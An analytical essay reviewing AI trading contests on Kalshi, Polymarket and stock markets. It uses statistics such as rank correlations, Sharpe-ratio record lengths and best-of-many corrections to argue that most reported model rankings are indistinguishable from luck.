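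### Whether the ranking reflects skill

Zhang and colleagues attribute the spread between the models to systematic differences rather than "market luck". The differences they list are accuracy in a model's first bet on a market, discipline about risk and, in the second phase, the decision whether to keep trading. If the differences were systematic, a model that did well in the first phase should tend to do well in the second.

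The ranking largely reversed in the second phase. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, the two worst models of the first phase, lost the least in the second. Grok 4.20 fell from first place to fifth, and Claude fell from joint second to last. The rank correlation between the two phases is about −0.8, on a scale where +1 means identical rankings and −1 means exactly reversed rankings.

Lasting skill should have produced a positive correlation, and there is no sign of one. The negative correlation does not show that good traders turned into bad ones, because a random second ranking would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 7% of the time. The calculation is also slightly biased towards a negative result because both phases use the February 14 balance. An account undervalued that day would look worse in the first phase and better in the second.

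Reduced trading could explain much of the reversal. A model that loses money on most of its trades can improve its results by stopping, and the paper's remark about the decision to keep trading suggests that some did. The paper reports 664 trades by Gemini in the first phase and the same number for all 57 days. If both figures are right, Gemini made no trades in the second phase, and its 7% loss came from positions it already held. The total returns would then partly reflect how soon each model stopped trading. To separate this from forecasting skill, the organisers would need to publish the amount each model traded in each phase and its profit per dollar traded.

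The evidence that accuracy drove the results is also inconsistent. The rank correlation between models' win rates on settled bets and their performance was about +0.8 in the first phase and about −0.8 in the second. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call settlement accuracy the strongest predictor over the whole period. The paper also gives Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.1 Fast each the same win rate for the first phase as for the full 57 days, so either few of their bets settled after February 14 or one set of figures is out of date. It lists GPT-5.2's largest drawdown as 18.4%, but the correct figure must be at least 20.5%, because the account went from $10,000 to $7,950.

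Accuracy on settled bets largely repeats the financial result, because a model whose bets lose will lose money whether it forecast badly or was unlucky. Grok 4.1 Fast's percentages fit 6 wins in 39 settled bets, but someone who paid 15 cents per contract would break even at that rate. Grok's largest single loss was $500, and six losses of that size would account for almost its entire deficit.

The best evidence on whether trading success persists comes from Grok 4.20, which ran twice. Before the main contest, it traded on Kalshi for 23 days and made 10.9%, the only profitable real-money run on Kalshi that Arcada Labs had recorded. In the main contest, its account climbed to $11,555 by February 6, after 17 days of correct predictions. On February 11, the account lost 9% in under six hours when several related bets settled against it, and it finished the contest down 20%.

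Zhang and colleagues point out that the model won 55.2% of its settled bets in the earlier run, above a "random 50% baseline". No such baseline exists, because the win rate needed to break even depends on the prices of the contracts. Its average win of $63.89 and average loss of $3.23 are more informative. Either it bought very cheap contracts or it happened to bet much more on the ones that won. The published averages and total profit suggest about 30 settled bets, too few to tell whether its method was good or it was lucky.

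*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) calculates how many forecasts would be enough in a contest where models give probabilities for Polymarket questions but do not trade. Each forecast gets a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A model's edge is the market price's score minus the model's score. For example, if the market price is 0.60, a model's forecast is 0.80 and the event happens, the market scores 0.16 and the model scores 0.04, so the model's edge is 0.12.

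Reliably detecting an average edge of 0.02 takes about 350 settled forecasts, and detecting an edge of 0.01 takes about four times as many. These are large edges. Even a model that always knew the true probability would have an average edge of 0.02 only if market prices were typically wrong by about 14 cents.

The six models in Prediction Arena had 700 settled bets between them, or about 117 each. Many of those bets were linked. The markets included daily temperatures in New York, Miami and Denver, which gives 171 combinations of city and day over the whole contest. Two bets on the temperature in Miami on the same afternoon depend largely on the same outcome.

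### The smaller losses on Polymarket

From February 9 to March 9, the six models also traded with real money on Polymarket, where they could search the entire exchange for markets.

| Model | Trades | Win rate on settled bets | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | none | 0.00% |
| GLM-4.7 | 95 | 10.5% | −0.09% |
| GPT-5.2 | 127 | 43.5% | −0.42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 155 | 14.3% | −1.81% |
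| Grok 4.20 | 18 | 71.4% | −1.85% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 | 33.3% | −2.68% |

The average return on Polymarket was −1.1%. Zhang and colleagues compare this with an average of −22.6% on Kalshi over what they describe as the same four weeks, and conclude that platform design has a profound effect.

The −22.6% figure for Kalshi does not fit the paper's table. The second-phase returns, which cover all but the first six days of the Polymarket run, average −11.4%. For −22.6% to be right, the accounts would have to have lost less than 2% in the first four weeks of the contest and then about 12% between February 9 and 14. But Gemini had been falling steadily since January 13, and Grok 4.1 Fast lost 5.8% in one session on February 2 and 6.6% in another on February 5. The figure is much closer to the average for all 57 days, −24.0%, and probably describes that longer period. The real loss on Kalshi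 during the Polymarket run was perhaps 11% to 15%.

That still leaves a wide gap, but the models also traded much less on Polymarket. They made 481 trades in 29 days, about 17 a day in total, compared with 51 a day on Kalshi. One of the six made no trades, and its zero return raises the average. The loss per trade was also smaller, about $1.40 against $4.90. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much money the models had at stake, so the smaller losses could reflect better choices or just smaller bets. An account with $500 in contracts and $9,500 in cash cannot lose more than 5%, however bad the model's forecasts are. If the average Polymarket trade was a little under a third the size of the average Kalshi trade, the models lost about as much per dollar bet on both exchanges.

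Grok 4.20's win rate of 71.4%, which the paper's abstract presents as the highest on any platform, is based on very few bets. The model made 18 trades in total, so the rate must be 5 wins out of 7 or 10 out of 14. A fair coin would come up heads at least five times in seven tosses 23% of the time. Grok 4.20 lost about $185 despite this win rate, while GLM-4.7 won one bet in ten and lost only $9.

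Grace Li, a co-founder of Arcada Labs, thinks the freedom to choose markets explains the gap. In La Nación's *Los traders de IA ya están probando los mercados de predicción*, from April 2026, she said the team had not realised how much difference this freedom would make to the models. The idea is plausible because a trader with no edge in weather markets can skip them. Trading software from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also deliberately skips some markets, including sports, crypto and questions on which insiders may know more. A proper test would compare the same model with a fixed list of markets and with a free choice, on one exchange and with the same amount invested.

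Four newer models joined on March 6 but traded simulated money for only three days. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.0% on Polymarket and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1%. On Kalshi, GPT-5.4 gained 1.2% with five trades. The simulated orders always went through, whereas the exchange often could not fill the live models' orders. Zhang and colleagues warn that chance can move a three-day result by 5% either way, so the 6% gain should not be compared with the real-money returns, although they describe it in their abstract as the best of any model.

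### From accurate forecasts to profit

AI forecasters have improved a great deal since then. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026, the latter far too small to distinguish from zero. The top four individual places still went to humans.

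In September, AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July, using a separate set of questions, that AI models had likely matched people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Most of these systems add research software and several rounds of checking to an ordinary language model, so they are better equipped than the agents in Prediction Arena.

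However, a trader makes money only where the price is wrong, and being as accurate as the crowd does not guarantee that. A model that copied market prices would be as accurate as the market, but its edge in Foresight Arena would be zero. Suppose instead that a model makes its own forecasts, which are as accurate as the market's but have different errors. If the market price is $0.50 and the model's forecast is 60%, the best guess is 55%, because the two are equally reliable. The expected profit is then 5 cents, half what the model's forecast implies. If the model's errors are typically twice as large as the market's, the best guess is only 52%, and the spread and fees can easily wipe out the expected profit of 2 cents.

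A model can profit without being better than the market, provided it has different information and allows for its own errors. The model and the crowd draw on much of the same news, so most of their disagreements are small. The model is most likely to have missed something when the disagreement is large, which is also when a trade looks more tempting.

FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes a simulated $100,000 portfolio that the company's system built on February 26, 2026, by comparing its forecasts for 153 Kalshi markets with the prices. The largest disagreement was over whether SpaceX would launch more than 12 rockets that month. The market price implied a 6% chance, while the system forecast 45%. Only two days of February remained, so the launch count was mostly settled and the market was probably right.

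Four of the portfolio's 24 positions, with 31% of the money invested, gained if Jasmine Crockett beat James Talarico in a Texas primary, though FutureSearch presents the portfolio's variety as a strength. The simulation filled orders from the actual offers on the exchange and could invest only about half of the $100,000. It completely filled just eight positions and put $60 into the SpaceX bet.

Later results look better. FutureSearch's Kalshi portfolio grew 6% between June and September, from a starting value of $100,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The newspaper describes this as a real-world gain, though the company's February portfolio was simulated. Three months of profit is encouraging, but it is still a short record because the bets are long-running and overlap.

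Theo Summer, co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. But his result was picked out from a very large number of traders. With fair bets, the chance of multiplying a stake 55,000 times is at most 1 in 55,000, so if a million people kept staking all their winnings, up to 18 could be expected to get there by luck. Luck is a much weaker explanation if the money came from thousands of small bets, but Summer's full trading record is not public. Reports also differ on how much of the trading he did himself. The Straits Times writes that he used AI tools, while Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* credits the AI with the trades.

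Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, believes the story and thinks it can be explained without superhuman accuracy. Plenty of people can find a mispriced contract, but it may take them hours, and they can invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can check hundreds of markets a week. The founder told Alexander that he could not repeat the feat from the new, higher starting point, because his system had already taken the easy money and others with similar systems were now competing for what was left. Such systems are cheap to build. Hindustan Times reports that the developer of the system that won the Metaculus Cup spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

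Li also mentioned newer internal runs on Polymarket in which Claude Opus 4.6 made a couple of "phenomenal" trades. She did not give the account's balance, and two good trades are weak evidence of how it performed overall.

A model can also make good forecasts but bet poorly on them. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells software for auditing agents, had 56 agents bet on Polymarket during the football World Cup, but did not disclose whose money they used. It calculated that 68% of the agents would have ended with more money if they had sized their bets according to their own stated probabilities. The company also faults the 24% of bets that went against the outcome the agent thought most likely, but such a bet can be correct. An agent that gives a team a 60% chance of winning should bet against it when the contract costs 70 cents.

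Forecasting tests and trading contests rank the models differently. FutureSearch had four models forecast 1,417 past events using only web pages saved beforehand. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, with a Brier score of 0.130, and a test version of Grok 4.20 was the least accurate, with 0.165. Yet Grok 4.20 had won Alpha Arena's Season 1.5 and led the first phase of Prediction Arena.

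## Live prices with simulated money

Researchers often test trading agents on live prices with simulated money because it costs much less. If 21 models each manage two accounts of $10,000, a real-money trial needs $420,000, while a simulated one needs only market data and payment for the models' use. A Bloomberg article carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026) suggests that trading contests may be short because the models mostly lose money. Simulated trials lose no real money, so organisers can run them for longer, add models, or test several copies of one model on the same market prices. They have made little use of this freedom. Reported results from the main simulated trials cover six to ten weeks of trading, about as long as Prediction Arena's 57 days, with one account for each combination of model and set-up.

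### What simulated orders leave out

A simple simulator fills every order at the current best price, whatever its size. Suppose sellers offer 1,000 contracts at $0.50 and another 1,000 at $0.53. Buying all 2,000 would cost $1,030 in the real market, but the simulator charges $1,000. This error grows with the size of the order. *LiveTradeBench* assumes that its agents' trades have a negligible effect on prices because it uses heavily traded shares and popular Polymarket contracts.

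A simulator that fills orders no real trader would have accepted can make a model's results look better or worse than they would be on a real exchange. Suppose a contract is equally likely to be worth $0.54 or $0.46, and a model offers to buy it at $0.48. A simulator that always fills the order shows an average profit of 2 cents. On a real exchange, a seller who knows the true value accepts the offer only when the contract is worth $0.46, so every completed purchase loses 2 cents. But if the model's trades are bad to begin with, the simulator exaggerates its losses by filling orders that would have gone unfilled on a real exchange.

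Some simulators also ignore fees and the gap between bid and ask. If every contract had a bid of $0.49 and an ask of $0.51, a model trading real money that moved a tenth of its account from one contract to another each day would lose about 18% of the account in 50 days from this gap alone.

### Shares and prediction markets compared

*LiveTradeBench* ran from August 18 to October 24, 2025. On each of the 50 trading days, 21 models received a list of their holdings, recent prices and news summaries, then decided what percentage of the account to put into each asset. In the stock market, they could hold cash and shares in 15 large US companies, but could not borrow or sell short. On Polymarket, they divided their money among the "yes" and "no" contracts of ten markets, on questions such as whether the US would enter a recession in 2025. The formula for the accounts' value does not include fees.

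All 21 models made money on shares, with returns between 1.8% and 6.3% and a median of 3.6%. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 lost money. The median return there was −22%, and returns ranged from 20.5% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to −57.6% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B.

The gains on shares are weak evidence of skill. The accounts could only profit when prices rose, and the models kept most of their money invested, with average cash holdings of 7.5% to 17% in late August. The results table doesn't include an account that simply held the 15 shares, so it doesn't show how much of the gains came from the market. The best and worst models were also only 4.5 percentage points apart. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found that two backtests of the same model ended 5.2 points apart on average when only the random seed (the number that starts the model's random choices) differed.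 Those backtests covered other periods, so the comparison is rough, but a gap this small could easily be noise.

On October 10, Amazon and Nvidia fell by more than 4% and every agent lost money. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the least because it had reduced its market exposure by moving money into cash beforehand. However, it finished the trial with the second-lowest return on shares.

The Polymarket losses are harder to explain. With fair prices and no trading costs, the average return should be close to zero. However, all the models chose from the same ten markets, so one shared misjudgment could cause losses in many accounts.

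The trial also compared trading returns with scores on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The rank correlation was 0.054 for shares, which is practically no relationship, and −0.38 for Polymarket. The paper interprets the Polymarket figure as a sign that models with higher general ability often trade worse. But with 21 models, chance alone produces a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 9% of the time. The results do rule out a close link between popularity as a chatbot and trading returns in these ten weeks.

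Success in one market did not predict success in the other. GPT-4.1 had the best return on shares but lost 34% on Polymarket. The older Qwen2.5-72B came fourth on shares and third on Polymarket, while the reasoning version of the newer Qwen3 came last in both.

*LiveTradeBench* also reports that models trained to reason at length gained no advantage, and suggests that they adjusted their positions too much. That explanation fits only two of the three reasoning models, and only on Polymarket, where DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning model had very volatile accounts. When trading shares, those two had the least volatile accounts of all the models, and the third, OpenAI's o3, made the second-highest return.

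The researchers tested whether the agents were guessing by recalculating the returns as if each agent had acted several days late. If a decision uses current information, the delay should make it worse. On Polymarket, longer delays reduced the average return by about 2 percentage points. On shares, a two-day delay raised it by 0.03 points. The researchers conclude that the agents did not act randomly. This is plausible for Polymarket, although responding to current information did not make the average account there profitable. For shares, the result suggests that the exact day of a decision hardly mattered.

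### Changing the model or the agent around it

Agent Market Arena tested the same five models inside four different agent designs. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) let each combination trade Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ether once a day in August and September 2025.

InvestorAgent is a single agent with a memory of earlier decisions. TradeAgent imitates a trading firm, in which analysts pass their views to researchers, who debate them before a trader proposes an order. HedgeFundAgent combines the opinions of 16 sub-agents, some modelled on famous investors. DeepFundAgent uses its trading history along with news and technical analysis. All four received the same daily prices and news summaries.

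The Tesla returns, in percent, show how much the combination mattered:

| Agent design | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvestorAgent | +33.0 | +40.8 | +10.6 | +11.6 | +28.9 |
| TradeAgent | −4.3 | −38.7 | +21.9 | −6.6 | −5.4 |
| HedgeFundAgent | −29.2 | −29.2 | −29.2 | −29.2 | −29.2 |
| DeepFundAgent | +13.9 | −5.5 | −8.0 | −15.4 | −7.0 |

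GPT-4.1 was the best model in InvestorAgent and the worst in TradeAgent, and its results differed by almost 80 points on the same share over the same two months. Qian and colleagues conclude that agent design affects results more than the model does.

HedgeFundAgent's results make this conclusion look stronger than it is. On each of the four assets, all five models had identical returns, volatility and drawdowns. To produce these results, the models would have had to make equivalent decisions every day for two months. The paper says its hierarchical design reduces differences between models, but a simpler explanation is that the choice of model never affected the orders, or that the paper reports one set of results five times.

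Without HedgeFundAgent, the results still suggest that design affects returns more than the model does, though less clearly. For Tesla, average returns ranged from −7% to +25% by design and from −4% to +14% by model. Design also made more difference for Ether. For Bitcoin, the model made more difference, with average returns ranging from −9.2% to +0.7% by model and from −6.6% to −1.3% by design. GPT-4.1's Tesla results also show that a model can greatly affect returns without having a consistent effect across designs.

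The paper's own table also contradicts its conclusion that the agents consistently outperform buying and holding. Of the 80 combinations of design, model and asset, 23 beat buy-and-hold, and ten of those are HedgeFundAgent's repeated results. Of the 60 combinations that use other designs, only 13 beat it, 11 of them on BioMarin, whose price fell by 6.9%. An agent can beat buy-and-hold on a falling share just by not holding it some of the time. None of the 20 combinations that traded Tesla matched its 46.9% rise. AI Street's *Benchmarking AI Agents in Live Markets*, which includes an interview with two of the researchers, more accurately reports that most agents still struggle to beat buy-and-hold.

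Part of the shortfall may come from how the researchers calculated returns. They describe "hold" as keeping the current position, but their formula gives a return of zero on any day when the agent chooses to hold. If they applied the formula as written, an agent that bought Tesla and then held it for a month would have been credited with none of the stock's rise over that month.

The risk measures can also mislead. The paper cites DeepFundAgent's Sharpe ratio of 2.45 on Bitcoin as evidence that memory helps an agent adapt to volatile markets. That account, run by GPT-4.1, gained 0.44% in two months with almost no volatility and no drawdown. An account that held a position on one profitable day and none on the others would have the same figures.

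### Currencies and US shares

The University of Hong Kong's business school started a trial called Agentic Trader in April 2026. The school's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) gives results for ten models after six weeks. Each model started with $100,000 and could trade major currency pairs, the S&P index and precious metals, with the same tools and leverage settings. The announcement calls this live trading, but it specifies only that the market data were live. The funds were probably simulated, since ten real accounts would have required $1 million.

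Qwen3.5 Plus gained 9.9%, and Kimi K2.5 and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite also did well. GLM and GPT-5.4 roughly broke even. Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax had substantial losses, and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1%. The announcement names Qwen as the most profitable model but, in a passage about risk, credits Kimi with the strongest return.

A general rise in share prices benefits every buyer, but currency trading has no equivalent, because a trader who buys euros with dollars is also selling dollars. A model that always goes long should therefore gain less from the habit in currencies than in shares. Agentic Trader has only part of this advantage as a test, because the models could also trade the share index and metals. GPT-5.4 kept its positions small, so its result near zero is weak evidence about its judgment.

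DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000 trades, and DeepSeek and Claude were among the biggest losers. The three most profitable models made between 500 and 800 trades. But trading less did not guarantee success, since Grok 4.1 Fast made only about 200 trades and was not among the leaders.

Another simulated contest began on November 19, 2025, one day before Alpha Arena's official season of trading in stock-linked contracts. In *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave each agent $10,000 in simulated money to trade US shares and exchange-traded funds every hour. The agents could search for news, query financial data and see their full trading history. By January 9, DeepSeek-V3 had gained 14.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had gained 0.7% and GPT-5 had lost 1.0%. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained about 4.3% over the same seven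 weeks.

Claude and GPT-5 had higher average scores than DeepSeek on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Jiang and colleagues call the mismatch between these scores and the models' trading results a paradox. They suggest that models tend to repeat the consensus view, which prices already reflect, and that the amount of incoming information overwhelms them and makes their reasoning short-sighted. According to the paper, Claude and GPT-5 sold during an early fall and then missed the recovery.

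These explanations may be right, but the researchers formed them after seeing the results, from four turning points in one seven-week period. If returns over a few weeks are mostly chance, they will not correlate with test scores, whatever abilities trading requires. The same objection applies to HKU's finding that its trading results did not match its earlier ranking of the models' reasoning. DeepSeek's lead of almost ten points over the index is notable, but a few volatile shares can produce such a gap in seven weeks. A comparison with shares of similar risk would be a better test.

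The paper also compares the models with two well-known investors, Bill Miller and Cathie Wood, using one fund to represent each. The funds gained about 10% and 8%, less than DeepSeek, and the paper attributes their gains to the investors' independent reasoning. Two funds' returns over seven weeks are not enough to establish how human experts compare with models, especially since a fund's price reflects holdings its managers chose earlier.

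### How common a profit is

Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle and co-founded the data company YipitData, tracked 11 market-related arenas. At least one model made money in each arena, but the median model was profitable in only two, according to ThinkAdvisor. The reported figures do not separate real-money arenas from simulated ones.

The first half of this finding is unsurprising. If eight models each had an independent 30% chance of making a profit, at least one would do so 94% of the time. The median is more informative because a single lucky account cannot change it much, but it does not show whether the models beat the market.

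Moran considers most of these experiments too short and noisy for firm conclusions. He also expects the same agents would do better inside a hedge fund, with proprietary research and better execution. Simulated trials fill orders automatically, which removes much of the execution problem, but the median results are still poor in several of them. Better execution alone is therefore unlikely to make a typical agent profitable.

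### Tests of newer models

Most live trials published so far do not cover the newest models. *LiveMACE* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max on simulated accounts from April 13 to May 13, 2026. The models traded six cryptocurrencies and 17 US shares. The trial measured their returns and also scored, from 0 to 1, how well they used tools and memory, followed rules and worked with other agents.

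No model scored highest on every measure. GPT-5.4 had the highest score for using tools (0.894) but scored only 0.634 for following rules. Gemini scored highest for following rules (0.872) but lowest for memory (0.497). Such scores can show weaknesses that a month's profit does not, because an agent can ignore its risk limits and still make money by luck.

GPT-6 Astra, a more recent OpenAI model, came first among nine models in *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test on past data from the Chinese share market. Each model wrote code to select shares, received feedback on how the code performed in 2022 and 2023, and then submitted one final strategy for 2024. Unlike simple paper trading, the simulation accounted for the strategy's estimated effect on prices.

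None of the nine beat a portfolio that held every share in equal amounts. This failure is informative despite the risk of lookahead bias, because a model released in 2026 may well have seen text about 2024 during training, which should have improved its results if it had any effect. The task differs from live trading, however, because the model fixed its strategy in advance and could not respond to events.

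### Where simulated and real-money results differ

The gap between the best and worst accounts is wide in both simulated and real-money contests, but its size depends heavily on the assets and rules. It was 4.5 points for unleveraged shares in *LiveTradeBench*, 25 points in Agentic Trader and 78 points in the simulated Polymarket accounts. It was 85 points in Alpha Arena's first season, which used real money and leverage of up to 20 times. Larger and more volatile positions widen the gap even between equally skilled models.

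The leaders also change from one contest to the next. GPT-5 came third of 21 on shares in *LiveTradeBench*, but lost money and trailed the index in the simulated contest that began in November. DeepSeek won that contest but came last at HKU, while a Qwen model won at HKU and in Alpha Arena's first season. Several of these comparisons involve different versions of a model, but GPT-5's two results come from the same version, and both are from simulated trading in US shares.

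Frequent trading brought no clear benefit with either real or simulated money. In the real-money results, fees directly reduced returns on each trade. In a simulation without fees, an active model's poor result must come from its choices of asset, direction and timing.

The two kinds of contest differed most clearly in their returns on shares. Every account in *LiveTradeBench* made a profit on shares, while most real-money accounts in Alpha Arena's stock-linked contest lost heavily. Real money probably explains only a small part of the gap. The simulated accounts could not borrow or bet on falling prices and paid no fees, whereas many of the real-money accounts used leverage and paid to trade. The November contest supports this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly broke even in it, trading shares hourly with simulated money during a period that overlapped with Alpha Arena's season.

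On Polymarket, the simulated accounts lost 22% on average, while the real ones in Prediction Arena lost about 1%. The simulation had no fees and filled orders perfectly, which would normally raise returns. The difference in the amount at risk is a better explanation. *LiveTradeBench* defines a Polymarket portfolio as made up entirely of "yes" and "no" contracts, so a model could avoid risk only by buying both sides of the same question. The agents in Prediction Arena could hold cash.

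Running real and simulated accounts in the same system would remove many of these differences. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a service that did so between June and August 2026. Users created their own agents to trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, mostly with $10,000 in simulated money but also with a small amount of real money. The agents as a group lost money and did worse than a benchmark of retail traders. An earlier service from the same laboratory ran 3,505 agents with their users' real cryptocurrency for 21 days, all on one Qwen model. Those agents each made about 100 decisions a day but showed no ability to predict the direction of prices.

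## Whether the results can be told apart from luck

While Qwen and DeepSeek were leading Alpha Arena's first season, Ross wrote a program that randomly traded the same six coins as the models, with similar leverage and a similar number of trades. Around October 27, both leaders had more than doubled their money, and about 10% of the program's runs did at least as well as the best model had by then.

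Ross considered 10% too high to rule out luck, since researchers usually require less than 5%. The figure also flatters the leader, because it compares a single random trader with the best of six models. If six traders act independently and each has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

A contest between six random traders would therefore produce a leader this successful almost half the time. At least two of the six would do this well about 11% of the time if they traded independently, though the chance can be somewhat higher if they often hold the same coins and so rise together.

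The 10% figure depends on how Ross built his random trader. More leverage spreads the random results further apart and makes a doubled account more common, so a simulation with too much leverage would exaggerate the role of luck. This mattered less by the end of the season, because the leaders had lost most of their gains when Ross published on November 14, and he found that none of the final results looked better than random. Nof1 had also warned that early successes might be luck.

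### How long a record has to be

A more general calculation gives the length of record that a trader needs before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Suppose an account's daily return above the risk-free rate has an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ. Over n days, luck typically moves the observed average away from the true one by σ ÷ √n, which is the standard error. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the test statistic:

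t = (μ ÷ σ) × √n

The part in brackets is the daily Sharpe ratio. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of days in a year gives the annual ratio, S. For a record of T years, this means:

t ≈ S × √T

A trader with no edge and no costs has a 5% chance of a t-statistic above 1.645. To pass this one-sided 5% test, a trader needs a record of (1.645 ÷ S)² years, where S is the observed annualized Sharpe ratio. That is about 2.7 years for a ratio of 1 and about eight months for a ratio of 2. Over 17 days, a trader needs a ratio above about 7.6 to pass.

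| Record | Length | Annual Sharpe ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, Season 1.5 | 14 days | 8.4 |
| Alpha Arena, Season 1 | 17 days | 7.6 |
| Agentic Trader | 6 weeks | 4.8 |
| Prediction Arena on Kalshi | 57 days | 4.2 |
| One year | 365 days | 1.6 |

Professional investors rarely come near the Sharpe ratios that the contests would require. *The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) lists Sharpe ratios for indices that track hedge funds by strategy. The highest is 2.3, and the composite index's is 1.0.

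The same test can be applied to profit. Suppose Qwen's account typically moved by 10% a day, which is consistent with its 39% fall in the final week of Season 1. Over 17 days, luck alone would give its return a standard deviation of 10% × √17, or about 41%. Qwen's 22% gain is about half of that, and roughly 29% of traders with the same volatility but no edge or costs would do at least as well. Qwen would have needed a gain of about 68% to pass the test.

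Measuring the account more often does not help separate skill from luck. A reading every three minutes would give about 8,000 returns in 17 days, but the Sharpe ratio for each interval would shrink as fast as √n grew, where n is the number of returns. The 10,000 or so decisions each model made in Season 1 therefore do not make up for how short the season was.

A short test also misses most skilled traders. Someone with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 2, which would be excellent, would pass a 17-day test only 11% of the time, compared with 5% for someone with no skill. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists ignoring this problem, known as low statistical power, as one of five common errors in using the ratio.

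### Fat tails and changing leverage

The calculation assumes that returns on different days are independent, come from the same distribution and are roughly normal. *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (Lo, 2002) works out how accurately a Sharpe ratio can be measured under these and less restrictive assumptions. It also shows that analysts cannot generally convert a monthly ratio into an annual one by multiplying by √12. For example, if a gain one day makes a gain the next day more likely, volatility over a year is higher than an estimate scaled up from daily volatility.

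Real returns often have fat tails, meaning that extreme days are more common than in a normal distribution. They can also have negative skew, in which the extreme days are mostly losses. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, took both into account when they calculated the minimum length of a track record. To show that the true ratio is above zero, the number of returns has to be at least:

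n = 1 + [1 − skew × SR + (kurtosis − 1) ÷ 4 × SR²] × (1.645 ÷ SR)²

SR is the observed ratio for a single period, such as a day or a month, and kurtosis measures how fat the tails are (3 for a normal distribution). With monthly returns and an annual ratio of 1, the formula gives 2.9 years for normal returns and 3.6 years for returns with a skew of −0.72 and a kurtosis of 5.78.

The correction matters more in a short contest, because only a very high ratio can pass and the formula's last term grows with the square of that ratio. For 17 daily returns, the formula raises the required ratio to about 8.2 if the returns are normally distributed, and to about 10.4 with the same skew and kurtosis. These figures are rough because the formula was designed for longer records.

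As López de Prado notes, only constant leverage leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged, and the models in Alpha Arena varied theirs from trade to trade. Suppose an account holds positions equal to its own value on 16 days and seven times its value on one day. If the market is equally volatile throughout, that one day accounts for about three-quarters of the variance of the result (49 ÷ 65), and the 17-day record provides little more evidence than one or two bets would.

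### The best of many accounts

Reports on a contest tend to focus on the winner, and the more accounts there are, the better the luckiest one will look. If results without skill follow a normal distribution, the best of six accounts will on average be 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. With eight accounts the figure is 1.4, and with 32 it is 2.1. The next table also gives the chance that at least one account passes the 5% test by luck, and the higher t-statistic the best account would need to keep that chance at 5%.

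| Independent accounts | Expected best result, in standard deviations above the average | Chance that at least one passes by luck | t needed by the best account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 1.64 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 26% | 2.39 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 34% | 2.49 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 81% | 2.95 |

The Season 1 results closely fit the pattern expected from six accounts without skill. Final returns averaged −28%, with a standard deviation of about 34 points. Qwen finished 1.5 standard deviations above the average, not much higher than expected for the best of six traders drawn from the same distribution.

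Nobody has published all 32 results from Season 1.5 in a form that allows the same check, but a rough one is possible. The accounts lost 33% on average, and Grok 4.20's best account gained 35% or 47%, depending on which figure is correct. Luck alone would be expected to produce a best result that high if the accounts' returns had a standard deviation of 33 to 39 percentage points. Season 1's standard deviation was in that range.

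Stronger evidence for Grok 4.20 is that all four of its accounts finished in the top six. If the 32 accounts had been independent and equally good, the chance of at least one model doing that would have been about 1 in 300, so separate strokes of luck are a poor explanation. But all four accounts used the same model to trade the same seven contracts over the same two weeks. If Grok tended to bet in the same direction in each mode and the market happened to move that way, one correct guess could have lifted all four.

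The same problem arises within a single account. If six coins each have a correlation of 0.7 with one another, holding all six provides about as much independent evidence as holding 1.3 unrelated coins. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* recommends treating the day, never the single trade, as the unit of evidence. In its data, calculating error margins from individual positions made them about 2.5 times too narrow, the same effect as counting each observation about six times.

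To judge a winner fairly, researchers need to know how many attempts it was chosen from. LeCompte, who summarises investment research, describes a calculation by David Bailey and three co-authors showing that someone who tries 45 strategies with no edge on five years of data is almost certain to find one with a Sharpe ratio of 1. In a two-week contest, the best of 32 accounts trading without skill should show an annualised Sharpe ratio of about 10.6.

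*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) introduces a version of the Sharpe ratio that corrects for the number of attempts and for returns that are not normally distributed. The correction works only if researchers count every attempt, including unreported ones. For trading agents, the count would include Nof1's trial runs before Season 1 and the many other contests that the same models entered.

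### Closing dates and single runs

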